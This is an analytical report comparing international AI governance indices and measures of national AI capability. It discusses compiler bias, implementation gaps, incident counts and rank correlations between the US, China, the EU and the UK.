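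Adams and colleagues published their index in 2026 but stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025. It therefore reflects the repeal but not the December 2025 executive order that sought to limit state laws. CAIDP published its 2026 edition in April. A few months can matter a lot for a smaller country. Peru came last of 40 in the safety index, then issued a binding decree in September 2025 that helped it rank 34th of 135 in the index by Adams and colleagues.

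Old data probably explains part of the US score in the safety index, but not the general disagreement among the rankings. If old data explained why some rankings put the US first, newer ones should put the US lower. CAIDP's does, but the readiness index of January 2026 and the Fudan index of July 2026, which both include capability, put the US first.

China rose from 23rd to eighth in the readiness index in a single year. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese strength, such as research output and models that rival Western ones at lower cost. But they also changed the index's question and framework that year, so it isn't possible to say how much of the rise came from changes in China.

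Some published readiness ranks are wrong. Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition of its index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it a month later. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) gives ranks from the first version, with China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. In the corrected version they are eighth, fifth and 43rd. Anyone quoting a rank from this edition should check which version it came from.

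### The compilers and their countries

Two Chinese groups produced three of the indices in this report, including the AGILE Index, and both groups have public funding. A national science programme and Beijing's municipal science commission funded the safety index. The president of Fudan University told China Daily that the central and Shanghai governments support the university's centre. China came third in the safety index, second in the Fudan index, and second and then first in the two editions of AGILE. In CAIDP's index, China is in the fourth of five tiers.

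National bias would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere disagreement, if researchers in Beijing and Shanghai think governance is about managing development and sharing its benefits and a group devoted to democratic values thinks otherwise. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. It helps to compare the Chinese results with those of other compilers who count similar things, and to ask how much China's place depends on contestable choices.

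On the first test, China's results look fairly ordinary. Stanford's tool, which also includes capability, ranks China second. The British readiness index ranks it eighth, but Iida and colleagues say this probably understates China's capabilities, because its government discloses little and its technology sector is largely separate from the West's.

The second test gives mixed results. The Fudan index's most distinctive dimension is inclusiveness, which rewards open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), multilingual models, and help with digital infrastructure in poorer countries. China leads it with 75.1 points. Inclusiveness isn't what puts China near the top overall, though a critic could say that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance chose a dimension that suits China. China averages 70.2 on the other three dimensions, only slightly below its total of 71.4.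 Dropping inclusiveness would widen the American lead from 6 points to at least 8, and China would almost certainly stay second.

The team's decision to count the China AI Development and Safety Network as a national safety institution in the safety index matters more. If the six pillars count equally and the network earned full marks, removing it would cut China's total from 72.7 to about 56 and drop China from third to seventh. The team was also lenient with other countries, as the Argentine unit shows, so it wasn't singling out China for favourable treatment.

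CAIDP has a different kind of stake, because it campaigned for the Council of Europe's treaty, helped draft it, and then made endorsing it one of its metrics. It also listed global support for the treaty first among its 2025 policy recommendations. An organisation that believes in a treaty will naturally think that signing it is good governance, and CAIDP is open about this. But this metric can't explain why the US ranks below the UK, because both have signed. Rotenberg's strong criticism of the Trump administration is a more plausible source of bias, since metrics on implementation leave room for judgment.

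Every index in the table that gives capability a large weight ranks the US first, including the Chinese one, so the fact that Stanford is an American university does little to explain why its tool does too. Oxford Insights ranks Britain third. It also works for governments as well as ranking them, and it invites them to send in evidence of their progress, which may favour those with the staff and motivation to do so.

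The ranking by Adams and colleagues is the clearest evidence that rankings don't simply favour the countries where they are produced. Their organisation is South African, but South Africa comes 77th, with a policy score of 10.8. Their main funders were a Canadian research agency and the British foreign ministry. Britain comes seventh and Canada 25th, two places above the US. The researchers believe that governance should protect human rights, and this belief affects the results far more than their nationality seems to.

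A ranking deserves somewhat more weight when it goes against its compiler's apparent interest. A six-point US lead over China is better evidence of American strength, on those measures, when it comes from a state-backed centre in Shanghai than when it comes from California. But a compiler may put its own country second behind a rival because readers will find that more believable than first. Unpublished rankings also can't be counted. A government-backed centre might hesitate to publish a ranking that put its own country 42nd, and a consultancy might hesitate to publish one in which its clients did badly.

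## Do the rankings measure governance that works?

The rankings all rely mostly on the documents governments have written, the bodies they have set up and the agreements they have signed. Any of these can exist for years without changing how people build or use AI. For example, Colombia's attorney general and ombudsman issued a directive requiring public bodies to disclose the purpose, data and developer of their algorithms. Adams and colleagues present it as one of three notable examples of such a duty. But the directive came out on 30 September 2025, the last day of the period their index covers, so they could credit it before any agency had time to comply. Peru's decree came out three weeks earlier.

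Governance works if it makes companies and public bodies behave differently and so reduces harm. For a law to do that, an authority with the staff and powers to apply it must check whether people comply and act when they don't. Researchers can usually find the law itself in an official gazette, but evidence of its enforcement and effects is much harder to find, and some of it is confidential.

It is also easier to find out when an AI safety institute opened than whether anyone acted on its tests. A signature on an international declaration is even weaker evidence that governance works, and Adams and colleagues give no credit for international commitments unless they are binding within the country.

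### How often governments act on their frameworks

Adams and colleagues recorded separately whether a country has a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) and whether the government has done anything to implement it. For example, if they found a framework on children's rights but no government activity on it, they counted an implementation gap. Where a country had a framework on one of the 17 policy indicators, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases. In the Global South the figure was 45%, which implies roughly two-thirds in the Global North.

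| Policy area | Countries with a framework | Share of these with evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | About 78 | 40% |
| Gender equality | 55 | 44% |
| Children's rights | 55 | 49% |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 49 | 59% |

Transparency is the area where most countries have a framework (58%), but it has one of the largest gaps. Governments are also much more willing to ask for transparency than to practise it, and only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithms. Canada and the Netherlands do, and both keep public registers, which are better evidence of working governance than a policy document.

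The 55% probably overstates how much governance works, because almost any government activity counts. The most common kind was training courses and workshops, which the researchers found in 70 countries. They found independent oversight bodies in only 28 countries, and systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22. For Brazil, Adams and colleagues cite a ministry's working group and a public hearing as implementation on labour protections. These may lead to protections later, but they don't yet protect workers.

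Other features of the method lower the figure. The team relied on public evidence, so it will have missed enforcement that governments do not make public. It also did not count any work by the European Commission to apply EU law, although that law provides the framework in 210 cases, perhaps a fifth of the total. Much of the AI Act did not yet apply when data collection ended.

Statistical tests can't settle whether an index measures the right thing. The *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) includes uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, which AGILE lacks. But if every recalculated version of the index counts a workshop as implementation, a country could hold a stable rank without much effective governance.

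### Serious misuse and a good score

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other parts of their index. The index is meant mainly to track governments' commitments and progress, and misuse of AI by governments lowers a score only through the penalty of up to 10%. A country with a perfect score and four or more documented kinds of misuse would still score 90, well above Norway's leading score of 75.3.

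The penalty counts categories of misuse, and researchers could record only one instance in each. A small trial of facial recognition in public spaces could therefore bring the same penalty as a nationwide system that tracks a persecuted minority. This lack of detail affects many of the 35 countries with evidence of misuse, because more than half of them had evidence of mass biometric surveillance.

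The penalty is also a percentage of a country's score, so it takes the most points from countries that otherwise do well. The published scores imply that the Netherlands lost nearly eight points and Myanmar, which has a military government, about half a point. Myanmar lost so little because its score before the penalty was only about 12 and researchers documented only one category there.

Capping a country's score would deal with serious misuse better than deducting points. CAIDP applies a similar rule by keeping countries that exclude civil society out of its top tier. A cap would still depend on what researchers can document, but a country could no longer make up for mass surveillance with a good AI literacy programme.

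### The World Internet Conference's assessment

A newer project requires evidence of action on many of its measures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet forum in Wuzhen. Yi Zeng, whose group produced AGILE and the *Global Index for AI Safety*, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group was Chinese. Contributors of content or comments included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. Some contributors therefore work for companies whose transparency reports and safety commitments can count towards China's result.

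The team used 130 yes-or-no questions to judge each country on 22 indicators, with evidence up to 31 August 2026. On each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and the team doesn't add up points. For reporting AI incidents, the main conditions are:

- **Tier S:** everything in Tier A, a formal way to share information about incidents, and either coverage of near misses or official responses to publicly recorded incidents.
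- **Tier A:** an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of authorities receiving or handling a specific incident since 2024.
- **Tier B:** a channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement, even if nobody has used it.
- **Tier C:** a public response to a specific incident, but no standing arrangement.
- **Tier D:** none of these.

A country whose reporting law has never led to a handled case therefore stays in Tier B. The team describes Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and only six of the 24 countries reach them on incident reporting. A safety institute on its own is enough only for Tier C under the indicator on coordination and regulation.

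| Dimension | Assessments in Tier S or A | Indicator that most countries meet | Indicator that fewest countries meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 of 24) | Resources and oversight of government AI (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
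| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Managing AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

These figures suggest that governments find it easier to set up institutions than to check what AI developers and users do. Adams and colleagues found much the same pattern in a different set of countries and with a very different idea of good governance, which makes the pattern more believable. Both teams rely on public evidence, though, and checks may leave less of it than institutions do.

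The exact gap between 51% and 36% means less, because the tiers are not equally hard to reach. The team's own rules distinguish adopting a measure from implementing it, but a country can reach Tier A for setting standards without showing that anyone follows them. It only has to have national AI standards, belong to the international committee on them, and publish a plan for more. Tier A for control over deployment is much harder to reach, because it requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country where no system needed any of these actions would not qualify.

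The World Internet Conference team says readers should not treat the results as a ranking. It gives countries no dimension or overall scores and lists them alphabetically within income groups. It chose the 24 countries partly for how much information they make public, and a "no" means only that its researchers found no evidence. This approach is more cautious than that of Zeng's earlier indices, which ranked countries by total score.

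### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reported incidents is an unreliable measure of whether governance works. It grows with AI use and press interest, and it can also rise because a country makes problems easier to report. A country with censored media could have very few recorded incidents despite a great deal of harm.

Different databases also give different trends. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, a rise of about 70%. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, grew by 46% in 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories and sorts them automatically. The conference warns that changes in coverage and collection can affect the total, so growth in the records does not equal growth in actual incidents.

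Even so, AGILE and the *Global Index for AI Safety* both subtract points for incidents. Zeng led both projects and the new assessment, which rewards countries for having a channel for reporting incidents and a legal duty to report them. A government that followed the assessment's advice could lose points in the rankings if better reporting led to more news stories.

The World Internet Conference assessment also includes a more useful measure: whether authorities responded to the incidents that public databases recorded in their country. A government has much more control over its response than over press coverage, but a country with no recorded incidents has nothing to respond to. An even better measure would be the number of serious incidents relative to how much people use AI, based on reports that companies have to file. Hardly any country could calculate this yet, since only six of 24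 are in the top two tiers for incident reporting.

### What trust surveys measure

Surveys offer a different kind of evidence: the views of people who live under the rules. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. These medians are taken across countries, and each country counts equally whatever its population.

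These figures measure reputation. Pew carried out the survey in the first months of 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so respondents can't have been judging how well those duties work. Few of them will have known what the duties were. Their answers probably reflect what they think of the EU, the US and China in general. The choice of countries also affects the results, as nine of the 25 surveyed are EU members and China isn't among them.

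Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 22% in Greece, yet Greece ranks 13th in the index by Adams and colleagues and India 46th. This mismatch seems more likely to arise because Greeks have little trust in their government on most subjects than because the index misses something Indians value. Trust matters for governance, since people who distrust a regulator may not report problems to it. But trust is a poor test of whether the regulator does its job, and AGILE goes too far in counting public trust in AI as a sign of effective governance.

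### The Doing Business precedent

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows what can happen when governments care a lot about a ranking. From 2003, the Bank compared how easy it was to run a company in different economies, eventually covering 190. Local lawyers and other experts estimated the steps, time and cost for a standard imaginary company to do things such as register and get a building permit. The Bank ended the project in September 2021.

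*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their regulations in response to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. India's government publicly set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But the Bank collected its Indian data only in Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms elsewhere in the country would not have improved India's rank.

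It is much less clear that the reforms changed daily life for companies. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, compared the index's figures for how long procedures should take with what managers reported in the Bank's own surveys. The official figures were a poor guide to the managers' experience. The paper argues that where the state is weak, strict rules often become a starting point for deals between companies and officials.

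The index also gave people a reason to change the data. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that staff altered China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, and that the changes kept the country at 78th instead of 85th. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her role. The firm also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

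No comparable scandal seems to have come to light in an AI governance ranking, probably because less depends on these rankings so far. But a government would have easy ways to raise its rank. In AGILE, naming an existing ministry as the national AI body can add more to a country's score than passing a comprehensive AI law. A few workshops would count as evidence of implementation in the index by Adams and colleagues.

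The World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, Business Ready, began in 2024. It surveys companies as well as experts, and scores the written rules separately from how well things work in practice. An AI index could similarly survey developers about whether a regulator has ever contacted them, or people who complained about an automated decision about whether anyone reviewed it. This would cost far more than reading documents, especially across 135 countries.

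### What indices are good for

Low index scores are more informative than high ones, provided that researchers looked in the right places and languages. A country with no law, no oversight body and no way to report incidents is probably not governing AI well, but having all three does not prove that a country governs it well. Adams and colleagues reduced the risk of missing evidence by recruiting a researcher for each country.

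Asking the same questions in many countries also reveals patterns that national studies would miss, such as governments regulating transparency far more often than they disclose their own algorithms. In a foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme says that the index is valuable for visibility as well as comparison. He also warns against reading poor implementation in developing countries as a lack of ambition, because many of these countries lack the necessary money and technical staff.

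Published criteria help too, even when they are imperfect. A government in Tier B for incident reporting can read what it would need to do to reach Tier A. Adams and colleagues counted 28 countries with independent oversight bodies, which gives campaigners in the other 107 something specific to ask for.

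## Who leads in AI capability, and by what measures?

The United States has the best AI models, the most computing power and the most private investment. China is second in models and computing power, and leads in research papers and patents. The European Union and the United Kingdom are far behind both on most measures, though Britain's position depends heavily on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. The main dispute is over how far China is behind the US, with estimates published in 2026 ranging from a couple of weeks to about nine months.

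### The best model from each country

Test scores are the most direct measure of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index, and released version 5 on 27 October 2026. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models, reports the version 5 score for Mistral AI, the EU's strongest developer.

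| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind (UK and US) | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI (France) | 26 |

Mistral's model does best on office work (40.6) and worst on science (13.0). An older comparison puts the three regions in the same order. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, while models released a month earlier by the Chinese company Alibaba and by OpenAI scored 139 and 147.

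The score of a country's best model doesn't measure how many good developers the country has. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the US has three leading companies while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead. That depth would matter if a leading company failed or a government wanted to restrict one. But it doesn't make China's best model any better, and Anthropic and OpenAI together hold the top five places on the October index.

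### How far behind is China?

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers (Rogelberg, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and a percentage lead in these ratings means little. If the American model had 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points. Under the standard chess formula, people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change the 56%, but it would shrink the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%.

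Other percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a "record-low 6%" in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), but Stanford's figure for March was less than half that. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, while on that month's Artificial Analysis index the best Chinese score was 21% below the best American one.

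It is more informative to ask how long ago American models reached China's current level. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Estimates for 2026 vary:

- **Four months:** the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones since January, according to Epoch AI.
- **Four to seven months:** the UK safety institute's estimate for two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks.
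- **Six to seven months:** the lag of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on cyber tests, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- **Six and a half months:** the lag of China's best models across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.
- **About eight months:** the US government's April estimate for DeepSeek's newest model, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports.

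Some of these estimates measure different things. Epoch's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. OpenAI has released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's average lag on that index this year is probably no more than four months. The American government's figure covers one Chinese company, which may not have had the country's best model. Cyber tests measure one skill, and Chinese models may be weaker at it than they are overall.

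The gap also depends on the date, because a single release can change it. In June, Artificial Analysis scored the best open-weight models at 44 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 60. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, and the best available model scored 56. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. The Axios article appeared that week. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

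In October, when Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 5, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. For the first time, most of the index relied on tests with private questions or answers. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so earlier versions may have overstated the ability of Chinese models. But version 5 also dropped some tests and added harder ones, and its points are not equivalent to version 4's. The wider gap is a reason to distrust claims of parity based on public tests, but it doesn't show that China fell behind in October.

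The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). The evidence for 2026 suggests a lag of roughly four to eight months, shorter for a while after Kimi K3, rather than a closed gap. Stanford's conclusion is reasonable as a description of which chat answers people prefer.

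### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI also counts "notable" models, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being highly cited. In 2025 the US produced 59 notable models, China 35, South Korea eight, and France and the UK one each.

The list changes as Epoch finds more models. Caixin Global (2026) reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models when Stanford released its report in mid-April. The higher numbers come from data from 22 April, but the ratio between the two countries hardly changed. A bigger weakness is that every model on the list counts equally, so a widely cited university project adds as much to a country's total as the most powerful model in the world.

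### Computing power

Developers need advanced chips to train and run large models, and most of these chips are in the US. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a summary by the bank MUFG, puts the US share at 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at less than 5%.

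Figures for China are especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one, while the shares MUFG reports imply five to one.

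Europe should have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The world already had 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so Europe's share will be below 7%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's and Germany's roles as marginal.

The number of data centres is a misleading measure of AI capability. The US has 5,427, the five EU members among the top 15 countries have 1,461 in total, Britain has 523 and China has 449. China comes last of the four even though it is clearly second in AI computing power, because the count doesn't reflect each site's size or purpose.

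More computing power doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model either. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, which came out two months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's capabilities index and Qwen3-Max scored 145. Epoch labels both computation estimates speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in computation.

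China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, and people sometimes treat this as a sign that it will lead in AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese developers are limited by chips and memory, which extra power can't replace. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips.

### Investment, research and adoption

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford HAI. The Chinese figure leaves out government investment funds, so the true ratio is probably well below 23 to one. The US also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

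China leads in the quantity of research. It accounts for 74.2% of AI patents and 17.8% of publications, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. It also produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents, which suggests inventors find them more useful. Patent counts also depend on how readily a country's companies file patents and its officials approve them. None of these figures includes research that frontier companies keep secret.

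The US still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Qian notes that researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US, and that 87 of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Counting talent by nationality would therefore include people who build American models in China's total.

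The US ranks much lower on adoption. Stanford HAI places it 24th, with 28.3% of people using generative AI, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. The same report gives overall adoption as 53%, which must use a different definition, since the country in 24th place has only 28.3%. Adoption rises with income per person, so Britain and the richer EU members probably rank above China. A country's adoption rate has little to do with its ability to build AI.

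### Which country gets the credit?

Google DeepMind is based in London and has a Californian parent company, so data compilers credit its models in different ways. Epoch AI writes that every frontier model since 2023 came from the US, but its table lists DeepMind's Gemini models under both the US and the UK. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the capabilities index in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 a month later. If DeepMind counted only as British, Britain would have had a strong claim to the best model in the world, although the two scores' margins of error overlap.

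Stanford's rule is to credit a model to every country where at least one of its authors works. But it gives the UK only one notable model for 2025, while its table of companies lists 14 under Google, which includes DeepMind. If all 14 also counted for the UK, it could have had as many as 15 and passed South Korea for third place. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to the country where the main organisation behind it is located. Poleg divides the computation behind a multinational model equally between the countries involved.

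It makes more sense to count DeepMind as British when measuring expertise, but as American when measuring control over powerful models, because its parent company can decide how much money and computing power it gets. The choice doesn't affect the EU, where Mistral would still be far behind.

Computing power is also hard to attribute to a country. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, and its estimates of smuggling exclude these rentals. If a Chinese company trained a model in a rented Malaysian data centre, the model would count as Chinese and the computing power as Malaysian. Attributing chips by owner doesn't solve the problem, because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

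The US leads in AI capability by model scores, China leads by patents, and neither leads by adoption, so the choice of measure will affect any comparison with governance. In the table below, DeepMind counts as American unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Order |
|---|---|
| Best model, October 2026 | US (58), China (46), EU (26). If DeepMind is British, the UK is second (50) |
| Notable models, 2025 | US (59), China (35), UK and EU (1 each) |
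| AI computing power, 2025–26 | US (72–75%), China (10–15%), EU (under 5%), then probably the UK |
| Private investment, 2025 | US far ahead ($285.9 billion). China has $12.4 billion plus state funds, so second place is uncertain |
| AI patents | China (74.2%). The US, EU and UK share the rest with all other countries |
| Citations of patents | US (over half), ahead of China, the EU and the UK |
| AI publications | China first (17.8%) |
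| Share of people using generative AI | United Arab Emirates (64%) and Singapore (61%) far ahead of the US (28.3%). The UK and richer EU members are probably ahead of China |

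## Do countries that lead in capability also lead in governance?

The ten countries with the strongest AI sectors are far more likely than others to have a national AI safety institution. But within that group, capability is a poor predictor of governance rank. An index that focuses on rights ranks some of the most capable countries well below less capable ones.

Many comparisons of capability and governance are circular, because capability makes up a quarter of the total score in both AGILE and the Fudan index from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. A country whose companies train more powerful models can therefore rise in both indices even if its government does nothing.

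### How much of the relationship is built in

A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose an index averages four pillars, one of them capability, and the pillars have no relationship with each other. Capability will still correlate with the total, because it is part of the total:

correlation = spread of the capability pillar / √(sum of the squared spreads of all four pillars)

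Spread here means the standard deviation. If all four pillars have the same spread, the built-in correlation is 1/√4, or 0.5. It is higher if capability varies more than most of the other pillars. This is the case in AGILE, where Zeng and colleagues find that scores for AI development and governance instruments vary much more than those for the other two pillars, with development ranging from 9.2 to 94.2. If those two pillars had twice the spread of the others, the built-in correlation would be 2/√10, or 0.63. A correlation of 0.6 between AI development and AGILE's total score would therefore not be evidence that capable countries govern well.

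AGILE's averages by income group show how much this contributes to the higher total scores of richer countries.

| AGILE 2025, average score | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |
| All four pillars | 55 | 45 |
| Without AI development | 57 | 52 |

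Rich countries lead by ten points in total, and six of those points come from the development pillar. Without it, their lead falls to about five points.

Dropping that pillar doesn't completely remove capability from the score. Two of the five dimensions in AGILE's effectiveness pillar, worth another tenth of the total, measure open models and datasets, contributions to AI software projects, and research papers. China and the US together have more than 70% of the influential open models and datasets the team counted. Fudan's inclusiveness dimension similarly overlaps with capability because it counts open-weight models.

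The *Global Index for AI Safety* has no pillar for AI development, but the company grades in its existential risk pillar cause the same problem. Only the US, the UK and China could gain points from them, whatever the other 37 governments did.

A large AI industry can raise a country's governance score through one indicator but lower it through incident counts. More incidents mean a lower score in both AGILE and the safety index, and the US accounted for 27% of the incidents recorded in 2024.

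### A worked example

Rank correlation compares the order in which two rankings put the same countries. It is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries, and d is the difference between a country's places in the two rankings. The example below uses the top ten countries from the 2024 edition of Stanford's capability ranking, as Kelly reports it, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* from February 2025. The safety index covers 40 countries, so the table gives each country's safety place among these ten only.

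| Country | Stanford | Safety index | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 4 | 9 | -5 | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 10 | -5 | 25 |
| France | 6 | 7 | -1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Singapore | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 94, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 94) / (10 × 99), or 0.43. There appears to be a moderate tendency for more capable countries to do better on AI safety.

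That tendency comes entirely from the US, China and the UK, which take the top three places in both rankings. If we re-rank the other seven countries from one to seven, their squared rank differences add up to 92 and the correlation is -0.64. If two rankings share a top three and order the other seven at random, the correlation averages about 0.6. The correlation of 0.43 for all ten countries is therefore lower than we'd expect if the rankings agreed only on the top three.

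The negative figure is fragile too, because it depends heavily on India and the UAE, which rank fourth and fifth for capability but last of the ten on safety. Among the other five countries, the correlation is -0.10.

Other sets of countries give different results. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends Stanford's data to 2024, and its new top five are the US, China, India, South Korea and the UK. Aigazine, a news site, lists the full top ten, in which Spain and Canada replace France and Germany. A third set is the G7 countries and China, using places from the 2024 edition as reproduced by the Federal Reserve (2025).

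| Countries compared with the safety index | Rank correlation | Without the US, China and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's top ten, 2024 edition | 0.43 | -0.64 |
| Stanford's top ten, 2025 edition | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| G7 and China, 2024 edition | 0.79 | 0.20 |

In each case, the correlation is much higher when the three leaders are included. Without them, it ranges from clearly negative to slightly positive, depending on which other countries are counted.

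### Why the example can't settle the question

Ten countries are too few for a firm result. A rank correlation among ten countries must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For seven countries, the threshold is about 0.79. None of the correlations for Stanford's two top tens passes. The G7 and China pass the threshold for eight countries, about 0.74, but they are a group of large economies and not a random sample.

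Stanford's ranking is also an imperfect measure of capability. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) lists responsible AI, policy and governance, and public opinion among the tool's eight pillars. A country can therefore rise in the "capability" ranking by passing AI laws, which makes the comparison circular from the other direction. The 2025 edition cut the scored indicators to 23 but kept a policy and governance pillar, according to AI Spectrum India, another news site. Users can change the weights, so anyone repeating the test could give the governance pillars zero weight.

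Changes in method can also move countries several places. The 2024 edition ranked Britain third and India fourth on data for 2023. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025), using the revised edition, puts Britain sixth and India seventh for the same year. This three-place shift is as large as many of the differences in the worked example.

Rank correlation ignores how far apart countries' scores are, and some are very close. According to the Federal Reserve's table, Germany had 18.49 points in the 2024 edition and Japan had 18.47, while only 1.6 points separated Canada in 14th place from Italy in 22nd. The US had 70.06. Rank correlation treats the gap between Germany and Japan as equal to the gap between the US and China, although only the second reflects a real difference in capability.

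### The top ten compared with everyone else

A test limited to the ten most capable countries can't show how they differ from the rest. The safety index allows a simpler comparison, because it lists which of its 40 countries have a national AI safety institution. By February 2025, all of Stanford's 2024 top ten had one except India, the UAE and Germany. Of the other 30 countries, only Canada and Argentina had one.

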